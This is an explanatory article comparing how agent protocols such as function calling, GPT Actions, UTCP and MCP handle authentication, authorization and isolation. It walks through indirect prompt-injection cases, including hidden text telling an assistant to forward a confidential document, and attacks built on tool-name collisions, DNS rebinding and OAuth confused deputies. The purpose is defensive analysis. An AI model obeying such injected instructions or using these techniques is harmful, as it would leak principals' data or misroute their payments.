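# How the security designs of agent interoperability protocols compare

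## What these protocols connect and how their security can be compared

An agent interoperability protocol is a shared set of rules that lets an AI agent connect to tools, data and other agents built by different companies. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as opening a file or sending a message.

A language model on its own only produces text. For it to act, a developer has to wrap it in a program that can call tools, and give it a description of each tool: its name, what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts. Somebody also has to provide a credential, because a company file store, for example, will not open a confidential document for an anonymous caller. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual arrangement to 2023, when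 OpenAI introduced function calling. The model reads a catalogue of functions and writes a request as structured data, which the surrounding program parses and runs. The program normally holds the credential. Much of the security problem arises because the model's output determines what the program does with the credential, even though the model never has to see it.

Early on, developers wrote the link between each assistant and each service by hand. Connecting ten assistants to fifty services could take 500 such connectors, whereas a shared protocol would need only sixty implementations. IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* likewise says that agents from different providers run in silos, and that joining them takes a tailored connector for every kind of interaction. Ehtesham and colleagues report that, with function calling as it then stood, developers had to re-initialize an agent whenever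 a tool changed, and every framework had its own format for describing tools. They add that login tokens, rate limits and access rules were ad hoc, which raised the risk of unauthorized calls. Better security was therefore part of the case for common protocols by 2025, at least among people surveying the field.

### The designs and their different jobs

The oldest design builds function calling on OpenAPI, a standard format for describing the operations of a web service. Before the agent runs, a developer turns such a description into a curated tool list, a fixed set of functions that the model may call.

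Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. In MCP, the host is the application the user runs, the client is the connector inside it, and the server is the program that offers tools. MCP allows runtime discovery, which means the agent can query a server for its list of tools while running.

A skill is a folder of instructions for the model to follow, and often scripts for the computer to run, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Its purpose is more to package know-how than to exchange messages. Interactive chat apps let a tool's provider place a working interface, such as a form or a file picker, inside the conversation, so the user clicks on a third party's buttons in a window that belongs to the assistant.

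Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company and run on different software. Google launched the protocol in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation now manages it. Each A2A agent publishes an agent card, a machine-readable document that lists its abilities, address and login requirements. Decentralized agent networks, of which the Agent Network Protocol is the main example, aim to support the same kind of exchange across the open internet. They rely on decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which are tied to cryptographic keys that the owner controls without a central identity provider.

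Some of these designs compete. A2A, the decentralized networks and the Agent Communication Protocol, which IBM launched in March 2025, all connect agents to agents, while function calling and MCP both give a model access to tools. Others do different jobs, and one assistant could load a skill, call an MCP server and delegate part of the work over A2A within a single task. Ehtesham and colleagues treat the protocols they survey as stages of adoption, starting with MCP for tool access and ending with decentralized marketplaces. A ranking by safety would mostly compare designs that do different jobs, so it is more useful to trace the same request through each one.

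### One request and three questions

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to read one board document from the company file store and send a summary to an outside accountant. The employee is the principal, the person on whose authority the assistant makes its requests. This routine task involves confidential material, and the assistant should access only that document. The task is hard to secure because it legitimately sends information outside the company, so a rule against all outside sharing would block the employee's request as well as theft.

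*Where do the trust boundaries lie?* A trust boundary exists wherever one component must not automatically believe or obey another. There is one between the assistant and the file store, and another between the assistant and the tool that sends the mail. A third separates the employee's words from the words inside the document, although both reach the model as text. Designs differ in whether they mark this third boundary.

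*Whom does the design authenticate, and what does it authorize them to do?* Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that party may do. The file store might authenticate the employee, the assistant or both. Token exchange, in which a client trades one credential for another, can keep the two identities distinct. Someone also has to verify that the address on the outgoing message belongs to the accountant.

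*What does the design isolate from what?* Isolation keeps code or data in one component from reaching another. If the assistant has also loaded an extension for formatting spreadsheets, isolation determines whether that extension can read the board document or the credential for the mail service.

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an assistant can have a secure login and still run an untrusted script in the same folder as the company's files.

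### How OAuth lends out access

Several agent protocols use OAuth for authentication and authorization. OAuth is a web standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems that password sharing caused. The outside application had to store the password, often in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application that used it.

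OAuth separates four roles. The resource owner, in the running example the employee, can grant access. The client, here the assistant, is the application that requests access. The resource server, here the file store, holds the protected material. The authorization server, here the company's login service, issues access tokens. The employee logs in and approves the request at the login service, and the assistant receives a token but not the password. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, uses an almost identical example, in which a desktop assistant fetches a board deck, and insists on keeping the authorization server and the resource server separate. The login service issues the token, but the file store must still check it and apply its own policy on every call. The token lets the assistant use the employee's authority temporarily, with limits on what it covers and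 how long it lasts.

Two of those limits, scope and audience, matter throughout the comparison. Scope is what the token permits, such as reading but not deleting, and audience is where the token is valid. Scope can be only as narrow as the authorization server allows, so a grant for just one document is possible only if the login service and the file store support it. Dissanayaka's assistant requests read access to a single collection. If it then tries to open a restricted folder, the file store can refuse and specify the scope required, which the assistant can then request.

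Audience matters because most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines these as tokens that anyone who has them can use without proving anything further. It also describes a threat called token redirect. Suppose the assistant gives a calendar add-on a token for reading the calendar. If the file store accepts tokens from the same login service without checking which server they were issued for, the add-on's operator can use that token there. Audience binding prevents this by marking each token with the one server that should accept it, but only if servers check the mark.

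The assistant in the example needs two services, files and mail, and a developer might be tempted to request a single token for both. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, explain why that is a poor idea. Such a request asks for every scope at every destination:

{read, send} × {file store, mail service}

The combined permissions include reading the employee's mail. The task does not require this, but the token grants that access unless the login service removes it. Either service could also use the token to access the other. Campbell and colleagues therefore encourage limiting each token to one service.

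### Why a valid login does not stop prompt injection

Suppose all of that works as intended, so the employee is genuine, the assistant holds two narrow tokens, and both servers check them. But the board document includes a page from an outside supplier, and that page contains an instruction, in small pale type, for any AI assistant to send the full document to a second address.

This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. It is indirect when, as here, the attacker has no access to the assistant and plants the text where the assistant will find it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking when it causes harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* attributes the problem to developers building agents that combine trusted instructions and outside data into one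 input.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. Language models allow no such guarantee because they predict the next token (a fragment of text, unrelated to an OAuth token) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour the user's words or by putting markers around outside content, but neither method enforces that separation.

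A login cannot supply the boundary either, because the malicious request reaches the mail service from the authenticated assistant, with a genuine token, within its scope and for the correct audience. A mail scope typically permits sending and lets the caller choose the recipient. In *After the identity fix*, a 2026 SC Media commentary, the engineer Nik Kale describes a similar case in which a user asks for a summary of a PDF and the agent, following hidden text, changes a customer's email address and triggers a password reset. Every credential is valid. The controls establish who the agent is, what it may access and whose authority it carries, but not whether the user asked for the action. Timing makes this worse because, as Dissanayaka points out, OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, and the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later.

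### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, was stored in a directory named SYSX. The compiler also kept usage statistics there, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in the directory, which included the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one who had learned the billing file's name entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

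The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them, so no stolen password was needed. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. It had no way to specify which one applied when it wrote to a file. Filtering file names would not have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were proper. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

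The assistant is in the compiler's position because it holds the employee's authority and is steered by a sentence from the supplier, who has none. Tymshare's programmers could rewrite the compiler to keep its authorities separate, but David C doubts that anyone can do this reliably for a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He expects the risk to remain however good the filters become.

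Recent test results are evidence against the more pessimistic versions of that view. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. This is real progress, but testing against a fixed set of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent recorded no successful attacks, but the researcher Johann Rehberger later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample of targeted attempts. Similarly, CAISI found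 that attacks written specifically for a 2024 model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

David C therefore relies more on ordinary code that limits what the assistant can do once someone has fooled it. He cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. Applied strictly to the board document, the rule takes away the mail tool as soon as the assistant reads the supplier's page, which prevents the theft but also keeps the assistant from emailing the summary to the accountant. Kale, in SC Media, would instead have the software around the model sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for, which each tool then compares with what it is about to do. For this request the record would have to name the recipient, since "send an email" describes both the theft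 and the task. Permission to send one message, only to the accountant's address, would come close to Hardy's capability. The supplier's hidden sentence could still spoil the summary or add figures that the employee meant to leave out, but it could not change where the summary goes.

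## Function calling with a tool list chosen by the developer

With function calling, the developer's own code handles every tool call the model makes. The developer can therefore build a mail tool that can send only to the accountant, without waiting for a protocol to support that restriction.

### One call, step by step

For the board document, the developer might define two functions, `read_document` and `send_summary`. In the format that OpenAI's *Function calling* documents, each definition adds a setting called strict mode to the usual name, description and schema. The exchange then runs as follows:

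1. The program sends the model the employee's request and the two definitions.
2. The model returns a function name and arguments, such as `read_document` with `{"id": "board-november"}`.
3. The program parses the call and decides whether to run it. If it does, it contacts the file store with its own credential.
4. The program sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer or requests another call, here `send_summary`.

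Most of the security depends on step 3. One of OpenAI's code samples compares the function name with the names it knows and raises an error for anything else, so an attacker who manipulates the model cannot get it to call a tool that isn't on the list. Strict mode makes the arguments follow the schema, but a well-formed identifier can still belong to the wrong document. The developer has to check for this separately, for example by comparing the identifier with that of the file the employee selected.

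OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. In its example, a refund function takes no order number because the code supplies it. OpenAI lists this among tips for getting reliable calls, but it also helps with security. If the employee picks the accountant from an address book and the code keeps the address, `send_summary` needs no recipient argument, so the model cannot pass it an injected address. A separate setting limits the model to a subset of the functions on a given request. OpenAI recommends it for saving money on cached prompts, but a developer could also use it to withdraw the mail function once the supplier's page has entered the conversation.

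### What an OpenAPI document adds

A fragment of an OpenAPI document for the file store might look like this, with the login addresses left out:

```yaml
paths:
  /documents/{id}:
    get:
      operationId: read_document
      description: Returns one document from the file store.
      parameters:
        - name: id
          in: path
          required: true
          schema: {type: string}
      security:
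        - companyLogin: [documents.read]
components:
  securitySchemes:
    companyLogin:
      type: oauth2
      flows:
        authorizationCode:
          scopes:
            documents.read: Read documents
```

Software that turns this fragment into a function definition typically passes the model the operation's name, description and parameters. The program uses the security scheme, which specifies that the file store uses OAuth and that reading requires the scope `documents.read`. OpenAI's function format has no field for this information, so the model's input normally includes neither the scheme nor the token. Nor does it include whose authority the call will use, unless the developer states this in the description.

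The scheme omits a good deal that even the program needs. The OpenAPI Initiative's *Describing API Security* treats onboarding and key exchange as out of scope, so a developer has to find out elsewhere how to obtain a credential. The fragment doesn't specify which documents this employee may open, or indicate that a document may contain text written by outsiders. API keys are described in even less detail. The list that holds OAuth scopes stays empty for them, so a reader can't tell from the description whether a key permits only reading or also deleting.

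Platforms also differ on whether they use the scheme. Microsoft requires it in the OpenAPI document for any API plugin for its Copilot assistant that uses an OAuth login. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a gateway that turns OpenAPI operations into tools, but AWS's *OpenAPI schema targets* lists security schemes as unsupported, so an administrator configures the login separately.

### Hosted actions and direct calls

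GPT Actions, OpenAI's hosted form of this design, let the builder of a custom version of ChatGPT connect it to an outside service. As *Configuring actions in GPTs* explains, the builder pastes in an OpenAPI document or imports it from a web address, then chooses OAuth, an API key or no authentication. ChatGPT makes the call, so the builder no longer writes the code that decides whether to run it.

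Other controls partly replace that code. Workspace administrators can restrict actions to approved domains, and a builder can mark an operation as "consequential", which makes ChatGPT ask the user every time. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, ChatGPT treats unmarked operations as consequential, except for GET operations, which normally only retrieve data. An operation marked as not consequential gets an "always allow" button. The safeguard therefore depends on the builder marking operations correctly.

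Microsoft has a similar rule for Copilot. Once a user has approved a plugin, Copilot stops asking about GET operations. For other operations, it shows the user the data it is about to send, unless the plugin's developer changes this. In the running example, the assistant would fetch the supplier's hidden instruction without a prompt. The employee would see a prompt before the assistant sent the mail, and could catch the wrong address there.

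OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs, and with them GPT Actions, for December 11, 2026. Custom actions do not transfer automatically to the plugins that replace them. OpenAI's *Authentication* describes how those plugins connect to services through MCP servers. Developers can still use function calling, but GPT Actions, a well-known hosted version of it, are being replaced by runtime discovery.

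The Universal Tool Calling Protocol (UTCP), a draft proposal, removes the tool server. In *UTCP 1.0.0*, Radulescu proposes that each provider publish a "manual", a file that lists its tools and explains how to call them. The agent's client then calls the existing API directly, using credentials from its own configuration. If the client finds an OpenAPI document instead of a manual, it converts the operations automatically. Radulescu objects that MCP requires someone to build and maintain an adapter for every service and repeat the login and permission checks inside it.

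Part of that complaint is weaker now because developers can host a remote MCP server like any other web service, according to the August 2026 roadmap of the Model Context Protocol, although they still have to write the adapter. UTCP also doesn't restore the developer's review, since a client can fetch a manual at runtime and the provider can rewrite it. Some manuals can run commands on the user's computer, and Radulescu tells users to register only trusted ones. The draft lists as unresolved how a client should find and trust new providers on the open internet.

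### How a fixed list differs from runtime discovery

A curated tool list differs from runtime discovery first in who writes the tool descriptions that the model reads. With a curated list, the developer writes the descriptions or copies them from someone else. This matters because OpenAI inserts function definitions into the system message, where developers also put their standing instructions. With runtime discovery, the server's operator writes the descriptions, and a malicious operator can use them to steer the model before any tool has run.

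A curated description changes when the developer releases a new version of the program, but under the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a server may change its tool list over time. A server that supports change notices should send them to clients that have subscribed. Only 226 of the 1,470 MCP servers launched for Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) declared that support. The others could still change their lists, so a client that has received no notice can't assume that nothing has changed.

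A team can inspect and test a curated tool list like the rest of its code, though a developer who imports a schema without reading it loses most of that benefit. MCP leaves more of the review to the application and its user. It recommends, but does not require, that applications show which tools the model can see and that a person be able to refuse a call. It does require clients to distrust a tool's annotations, the server's own notes on how the tool behaves, unless they trust the server. A cautious client could keep an approved copy of every description and stop when one changes, which would in effect recreate a curated list. Even then, the service could start behaving differently without any change to its description.

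A curated tool list can be weaker in how it handles credentials, because the developer's program often holds the keys for every tool, whereas separate MCP servers can each hold the key for one service. Hosted platforms move the secret out of the developer's program. For example, Microsoft's *Integrate an API plugin with an API secured with OAuth* describes a vault that stores the application's client secret until Copilot needs it.

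*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested both designs with 3,250 attack scenarios and seven language models. Attacks succeeded 73.5% of the time against function calling and 62.59% against MCP. The paper attributes MCP's lower figure to the separation between the agent and the servers that run its tools. An attacker who intercepted the function-calling program's API traffic could add a tool directly, but under MCP the attacker had to break into a server to do so. But attacks aimed at the model itself succeeded most often against MCP, at 68.28%.

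These figures are weak evidence about curation. Both systems had equivalent tools, so the comparison did not test reviewed tool descriptions against unreviewed ones. Many scenarios also gave the attacker access to the system prompt or to traffic that an outsider normally cannot reach, and the models are now old. The result does support keeping credentials and tool execution out of the agent's main program, which a developer can do with either design.

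### What the developer's review cannot catch

The developer may approve `read_document` before the supplier's page exists. When the genuine file store later returns the page through the approved function, the program passes the hidden sentence to the model as part of the result. Gasmi and colleagues confirmed this kind of injection through tool output in both designs. A short tool list limits what the model can do next, but it doesn't make the returned text trustworthy.

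An over-broad API key can expose files even when the function list is short. Suppose the program's key opens the whole file store and the list contains only one reading function. If that function accepts any identifier, an injected instruction could make the model request the salary file instead of the board document, and the file store would accept the request because the key is valid. To prevent this, either the program has to check the identifier or the developer has to replace the key with a narrower token. If the key leaks, the function list offers no protection, because a thief can call the API directly.

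The imported document may itself be insecure, because OpenAPI allows placeholders in a server's address. AWS warns against placeholders that let a caller substitute any domain. Someone who controlled the value could redirect the request, possibly with the credential attached. AWS recommends a fixed address, or a short list of permitted values if the address must vary.

### Two servers with the same tool name

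*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when two MCP servers offer tools with the same name. In the scenario, a financial institution's assistant has to authorize a merchant payment through an approved provider. One server belongs to that provider, and the other belongs to an attacker and returns a convincing "approved" response. The attacker can make a server visible to the client, but cannot break into a machine, defeat encryption or intercept traffic.

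The team varied the resolver policy, the rule by which the client picks one of the two tools. Under first-match, the client picks the first provider on the list. Under best-match, it scores each tool's description against the task and picks the highest-scoring one, choosing at random if the scores tie. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Resolver policy | Condition | Wrong-provider rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
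| First-match, fixed configuration | Legitimate server listed first | 0 |
| First-match, fixed configuration | Attacker listed first | 1.00 |
| First-match, registry directory | File order favours legitimate server | 0 |
| First-match, registry directory | File order favours attacker | 1.00 |
| Best-match | Legitimate tool has the trust cues | 0 |
| Best-match | Attacker's tool has the trust cues | 1.00 |
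| Best-match with random tie-break | Attacker copies the description | 0.52 |

The rates follow almost directly from the policies. A deterministic rule gives the same answer all 100 times, and 52 out of 100 is about what a coin toss would produce. The experiment shows that a client that identifies a tool only by name and description can send a payment request to the wrong company, even when every machine works as intended. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because Anbiaee and colleagues built the client and used a scoring rule to imitate an agent's choice.

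The experiment also doesn't test runtime discovery, as the paper notes. The client collected both tool lists before the trials began, and in two conditions the servers came from a fixed configuration. Choosing servers in advance would not have protected the institution if one of them later added a tool with a colliding name, which the threat model includes. A curated function list avoids this problem when the developer's code ties each name to one address. Two imported OpenAPI documents could also both define `search`, but the developer can resolve the conflict before the program runs.

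Tool names collide often enough to cause problems even without an attacker. In its survey, Microsoft found name collisions involving 775 tools, and the name `search` appeared on 32 servers. In a forum report, *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a user of the Cursor code editor describes a call meant for the note-taking program Obsidian that went to a GitHub tool with the same name.

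The MCP specification does not guarantee that tool names are unique across servers, so it advises clients to add a prefix identifying the server. It advises against using the server's self-declared name as the prefix, since two servers may declare the same name. At the time of Microsoft's survey, Anthropic's Claude Code added prefixes, while OpenAI's Agents SDK stopped with an error when names collided. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI*, reports that OpenAI's coding agent has since adopted separate namespaces.

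A prefix ensures that a call goes to the server the model chose. But the model still relies on tool descriptions to choose, and an attacker can write a more persuasive one. Anbiaee and colleagues propose, as future work, binding each tool to its provider with certificates or signatures. Developers can already fix the provider in code for consequential actions such as payments.

### What curation costs

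Developers have to update a curated list whenever a service changes its API, and importing a schema does not remove all of that work. AWS's gateway rejects some common ways of combining schemas, so a developer may have to simplify a schema before importing it. The bigger limitation is how many tools a curated list can cover. Microsoft cites a catalogue from the automation company Zapier that has 30,000 tools across 7,000 services. No single team could review all of these or predict which one a user will want next.

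A model rarely needs so many functions at once, though. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 at the start of a turn because accuracy suffers with more, and MCP's maintainers also report that tool selection tends to get worse as lists grow. OpenAI's newer models can search a larger collection and load a function only when they need it. If the developer supplied the whole collection, the developer can offer more functions this way without letting outsiders add any, but somebody still has to maintain every entry.

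That upkeep seems worthwhile for a payment assistant with a few irreversible actions, but it is much harder to justify for a general assistant whose users bring their own services. Some products allow a compromise. AWS's *Amazon API Gateway REST API stages as targets* describes filters that let an administrator select individual API operations, which the gateway then offers as MCP tools. The agent still discovers its tools while running, but it can find only the operations the administrator selected.

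## The Model Context Protocol on a local machine and over the web

In MCP, the application the employee uses is called the host. The code that runs a tool sits in a server, which is often written by someone other than the host's developer. The host creates one client for each server it connects to. For the board document, it could have one client for a file server and another for a mail server. Each client sends requests to its server in a standard format called JSON-RPC, using `tools/list` to learn which tools exist and `tools/call` to run one, for example.

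This layout isolates the servers from each other. The mail server doesn't get the file server's credential, and it gets only the part of the conversation that the host includes in a call. But the host passes results from both servers to the same model, so the supplier's hidden sentence can still end up in a request to the mail server. The rest of MCP's isolation depends on where each server runs.

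### Local servers run with the user's rights

MCP's designers first had in mind a single application talking to a server on the same computer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client starts the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its standard input and reads replies from its standard output. The server takes its credentials from its environment (the named values a program receives when it starts) instead of using OAuth, so someone typically has to put an API key in the host's configuration.

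A subprocess normally has the same rights as the program that launched it. Even a file server that offers only `read_document` can therefore open the employee's tax returns or connect to any website. The tool list restricts what the model can request, but not what the server's own code can do.

The stdio rules do not require a sandbox, which would restrict the files and network connections that the subprocess can reach. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends one with a "should", which in specifications of this kind means that an implementer may depart from the recommendation for a good reason. Its absolute requirements for local servers, marked "must", concern consent. A client that offers one-click installation must show the exact command it is about to run, warn that the command executes code, and wait for the user's approval.

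Consent is a weak protection because an employee who approves a command that downloads and starts a package sees the package's name, but not what the package does. Security researchers and MCP's maintainers disagree about whether this freedom to run commands is a flaw in the protocol.

MCP also lets a host give a server a list of directories to work in, called roots. The list does not stop the server from opening other directories, and only the operating system or a container around the server can do that. The July 2026 revision deprecates roots and suggests passing directories as tool arguments or server settings, which don't confine the server either.

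Some local servers listen on a network port instead of using standard input. This exposes them to DNS rebinding, in which a malicious website changes the address behind its domain name from the attacker's machine to the visitor's. The visitor's browser then lets the page's script talk to the local server as though it were part of the website. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) recommends that local servers accept connections only from the same computer, but this doesn't stop the attack because the browser runs on that computer too. The specification also requires servers to prevent the attack by checking the `Origin` header, which identifies the site the page came from, and refusing requests from sites that aren't allowed.

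A proxy can expose a local server to web attacks even when the server uses standard input. In some products, the proxy is a background service on the user's machine that starts MCP servers on behalf of a web page. If an attacker gets a script to run in that page, the script can steal the page's token for the proxy and use it to start any command. MCP's guidance recommends, but again does not require, sandboxing the processes that the proxy starts.

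### Remote servers are web services

A remote server runs as an independent process, usually on someone else's machine, and handles many clients at one web address. The client sends every request as a separate HTTP POST. The server's code never runs on the employee's computer, so it cannot directly search her disk. But its operator sees whatever the host sends, and the server may hold many customers' data.

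The transport rules don't require separate processes or storage for those customers, so keeping them apart is up to the operator. Under the specification, a server that implements authorization must verify every incoming request and may not treat an open connection as proof of who is calling. Isolation between customers therefore depends mostly on correct authorization code, while protecting the employee's files from a local server depends on a sandbox that the client might not provide.

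### Five revisions of the authorization rules

MCP launched with no authorization framework, and its maintainers have changed the rules in every revision since.

| Revision | Main authorization changes | How an unknown client identifies itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024-11-05 | No framework; clients and servers could arrange their own | Not specified |
| 2025-03-26 | Optional framework for HTTP, based on OAuth 2.1 | Dynamic registration recommended |
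| 2025-06-18 | MCP server becomes an OAuth resource server and publishes the location of its login service; clients must name the server that a token is for | Dynamic registration recommended |
| 2025-11-25 | Servers can request further scopes as a task needs them; clients must support a second way of finding a login service's details | Metadata documents recommended; dynamic registration optional |
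| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check the issuer of a login response when the response names one; stored client credentials stay with the login service that issued them | Metadata documents recommended; dynamic registration deprecated |

The June 2025 revision made the largest structural change by separating the server that holds the data from the service that issues tokens, as OAuth's designers intended. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025), which the maintainers published alongside that revision, already covered confused deputies. The July 2026 changes to authorization are smaller, and most of them close gaps in an existing flow.

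### Authorization is still optional

According to some accounts of these revisions, OAuth has become compulsory. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, dates the change to November 2025 and says it covers all HTTP servers. *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri for the security company Akamai, says the July 2026 revision "forces" a move to strict OAuth 2.1.

The specification contradicts both. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, in its current version, makes authorization optional for every implementation. Implementations that support it over HTTP "should" follow the framework, while those using standard input should not. The November 2025 text has the same wording, as does an earlier text copied into the repository *Model Context Protocol in OCaml*. The confusion probably comes from the many "musts" further down. For example, a login service that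 takes part in the flow must implement OAuth 2.1, but a server can conform to MCP without any login. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also lets a client and server agree on their own scheme.

Making authorization optional is defensible because some servers, such as one that publishes weather forecasts, have nothing to protect. But it also lets an operator put a company's files on the open web with no login and still meet every mandatory rule. The transport page recommends authentication for all connections but doesn't require it.

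Published shares of MCP servers without authentication differ widely and mean little unless the source states what was counted. A survey that includes local servers will find few using OAuth because, under the specification, local servers should not use it. A remote server without OAuth may still require an API key, and one that lists its tools to strangers may require a login before running any of them. Hyrax's post reports that 91.5% of servers do not use the authorization layer that the July revision strengthened, but the share of remote servers that a stranger could operate may be much lower. Measuring that share would require calling remote servers without credentials and separating those that only respond from those that run tools or return private data.

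Individual cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Researchers at Akamai examined MCP servers for three database products, Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba's RDS. They found missing authentication, data exposed to callers who had not logged in, and a way to inject database commands. The flaw in the Pinot server scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale.

### From a refused request to a login page

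Suppose the company's file server is remote and does use MCP's authorization framework. The assistant has never connected to it before, so it sends a request without a token. The server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://files.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="documents.read"
```

The 401 reply stops anonymous access. The protocol also recommends, but does not require, that the reply name the scope the request needs. Naming it limits the damage if someone later steals the token. If the server leaves the scope out, the client requests every scope the server advertises, so a careless operator who advertises all of them can end up with tokens that permit far more than reading.

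The assistant then fetches the resource metadata from that address. The metadata identifies the file server's login service, which publishes a second document listing its own addresses and capabilities. This discovery process replaces manual setup, and a later check against one attack depends on it. On its own, it provides little evidence that the login service can be trusted, because a malicious MCP server can name one that the attacker runs.

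Discovery also creates a new risk, because the client fetches addresses that a stranger has chosen. If the assistant runs in a company's cloud account, a malicious server can list an internal address, such as the one from which cloud machines collect their credentials, and the assistant will request it from inside the company's network. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery. MCP's guidance requires clients that run on servers to guard against it, and recommends blocking private addresses and checking every redirect. A hostile server can also supply a login address that is really JavaScript or a shell command, which could let even a remote server run code on the employee's computer. To prevent this, clients must accept only web addresses and must not open them through a shell.

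### Identifying the client

Before it can ask for a login, the assistant needs a client ID that the login service will accept. With dynamic registration, the older method, the assistant registered itself with each login service and received an ID. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, proposed that the ID be a web address instead. The address leads to a short document:

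```json
{
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "client_name": "Example Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
}
```

The login service downloads the document and checks that its `client_id` matches the address exactly. It also checks that the list includes the login request's redirect address, where the browser will go after the employee approves. This prevents an attacker from using the assistant's name to have the login result sent to the attacker's own website.

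It doesn't protect desktop programs nearly as well. Their redirect address is on `localhost`, the user's own computer, and the document cannot prove which program is listening there. Malware on the employee's machine can present the real assistant's ID, wait on a local port and collect the result, while the employee sees the correct name. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the login service to display the redirect address's hostname and recommends an extra warning when every address is local, but an employee who is used to seeing `localhost` may not find it alarming.

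An MCP server that sits in front of another company's service needs a further check. Suppose the server uses one fixed client ID with the outside login service for all its users. The employee approves access once, and the outside service stores a cookie recording her consent to that ID. An attacker then registers a new client with the MCP server, with a redirect address the attacker controls, and sends the employee a link. When she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The MCP server finishes the login and sends the result to the attacker, who can now reach the employee's files.

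This is a confused deputy attack, because the outside service grants the MCP server access based on consent the employee gave for a different client. The specification requires the MCP server to keep its own record of which clients each user has approved, and to show a consent page before it contacts the outside service. Changing the registration method would not be enough to prevent the attack, because an attacker can also host a metadata document.

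### Protecting the login response

The assistant now opens the employee's browser at the login service. With line breaks added and the web encoding removed, its request looks roughly like this:

```text
https://login.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://localhost:3000/callback
  &scope=documents.read
  &resource=https://files.example/mcp
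  &code_challenge=<hash of a secret>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

After the employee approves, the login service sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The assistant then contacts the login service directly to exchange the code for an access token. Because the code passes through the browser, another program may be able to capture it.

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) makes a captured code useless by itself. The assistant first generates a random secret, the verifier, and sends only its hash:

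challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

When the client exchanges the code for a token, it also sends the verifier. The login service hashes the verifier and issues a token only if the result matches the challenge. An eavesdropper who has seen the challenge can't work out the verifier from it. MCP clients must use PKCE, and they must stop if the login service's metadata does not show support for it.

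The `resource` parameter names the MCP server that the token is for, so that the login service can bind the token to that server. This binding helps defend against token redirect, in which one service reuses a token at another. The client must send the parameter in both the browser request and the later token request. However, login services may ignore it, and according to the specification, binding works only where the login service supports it.

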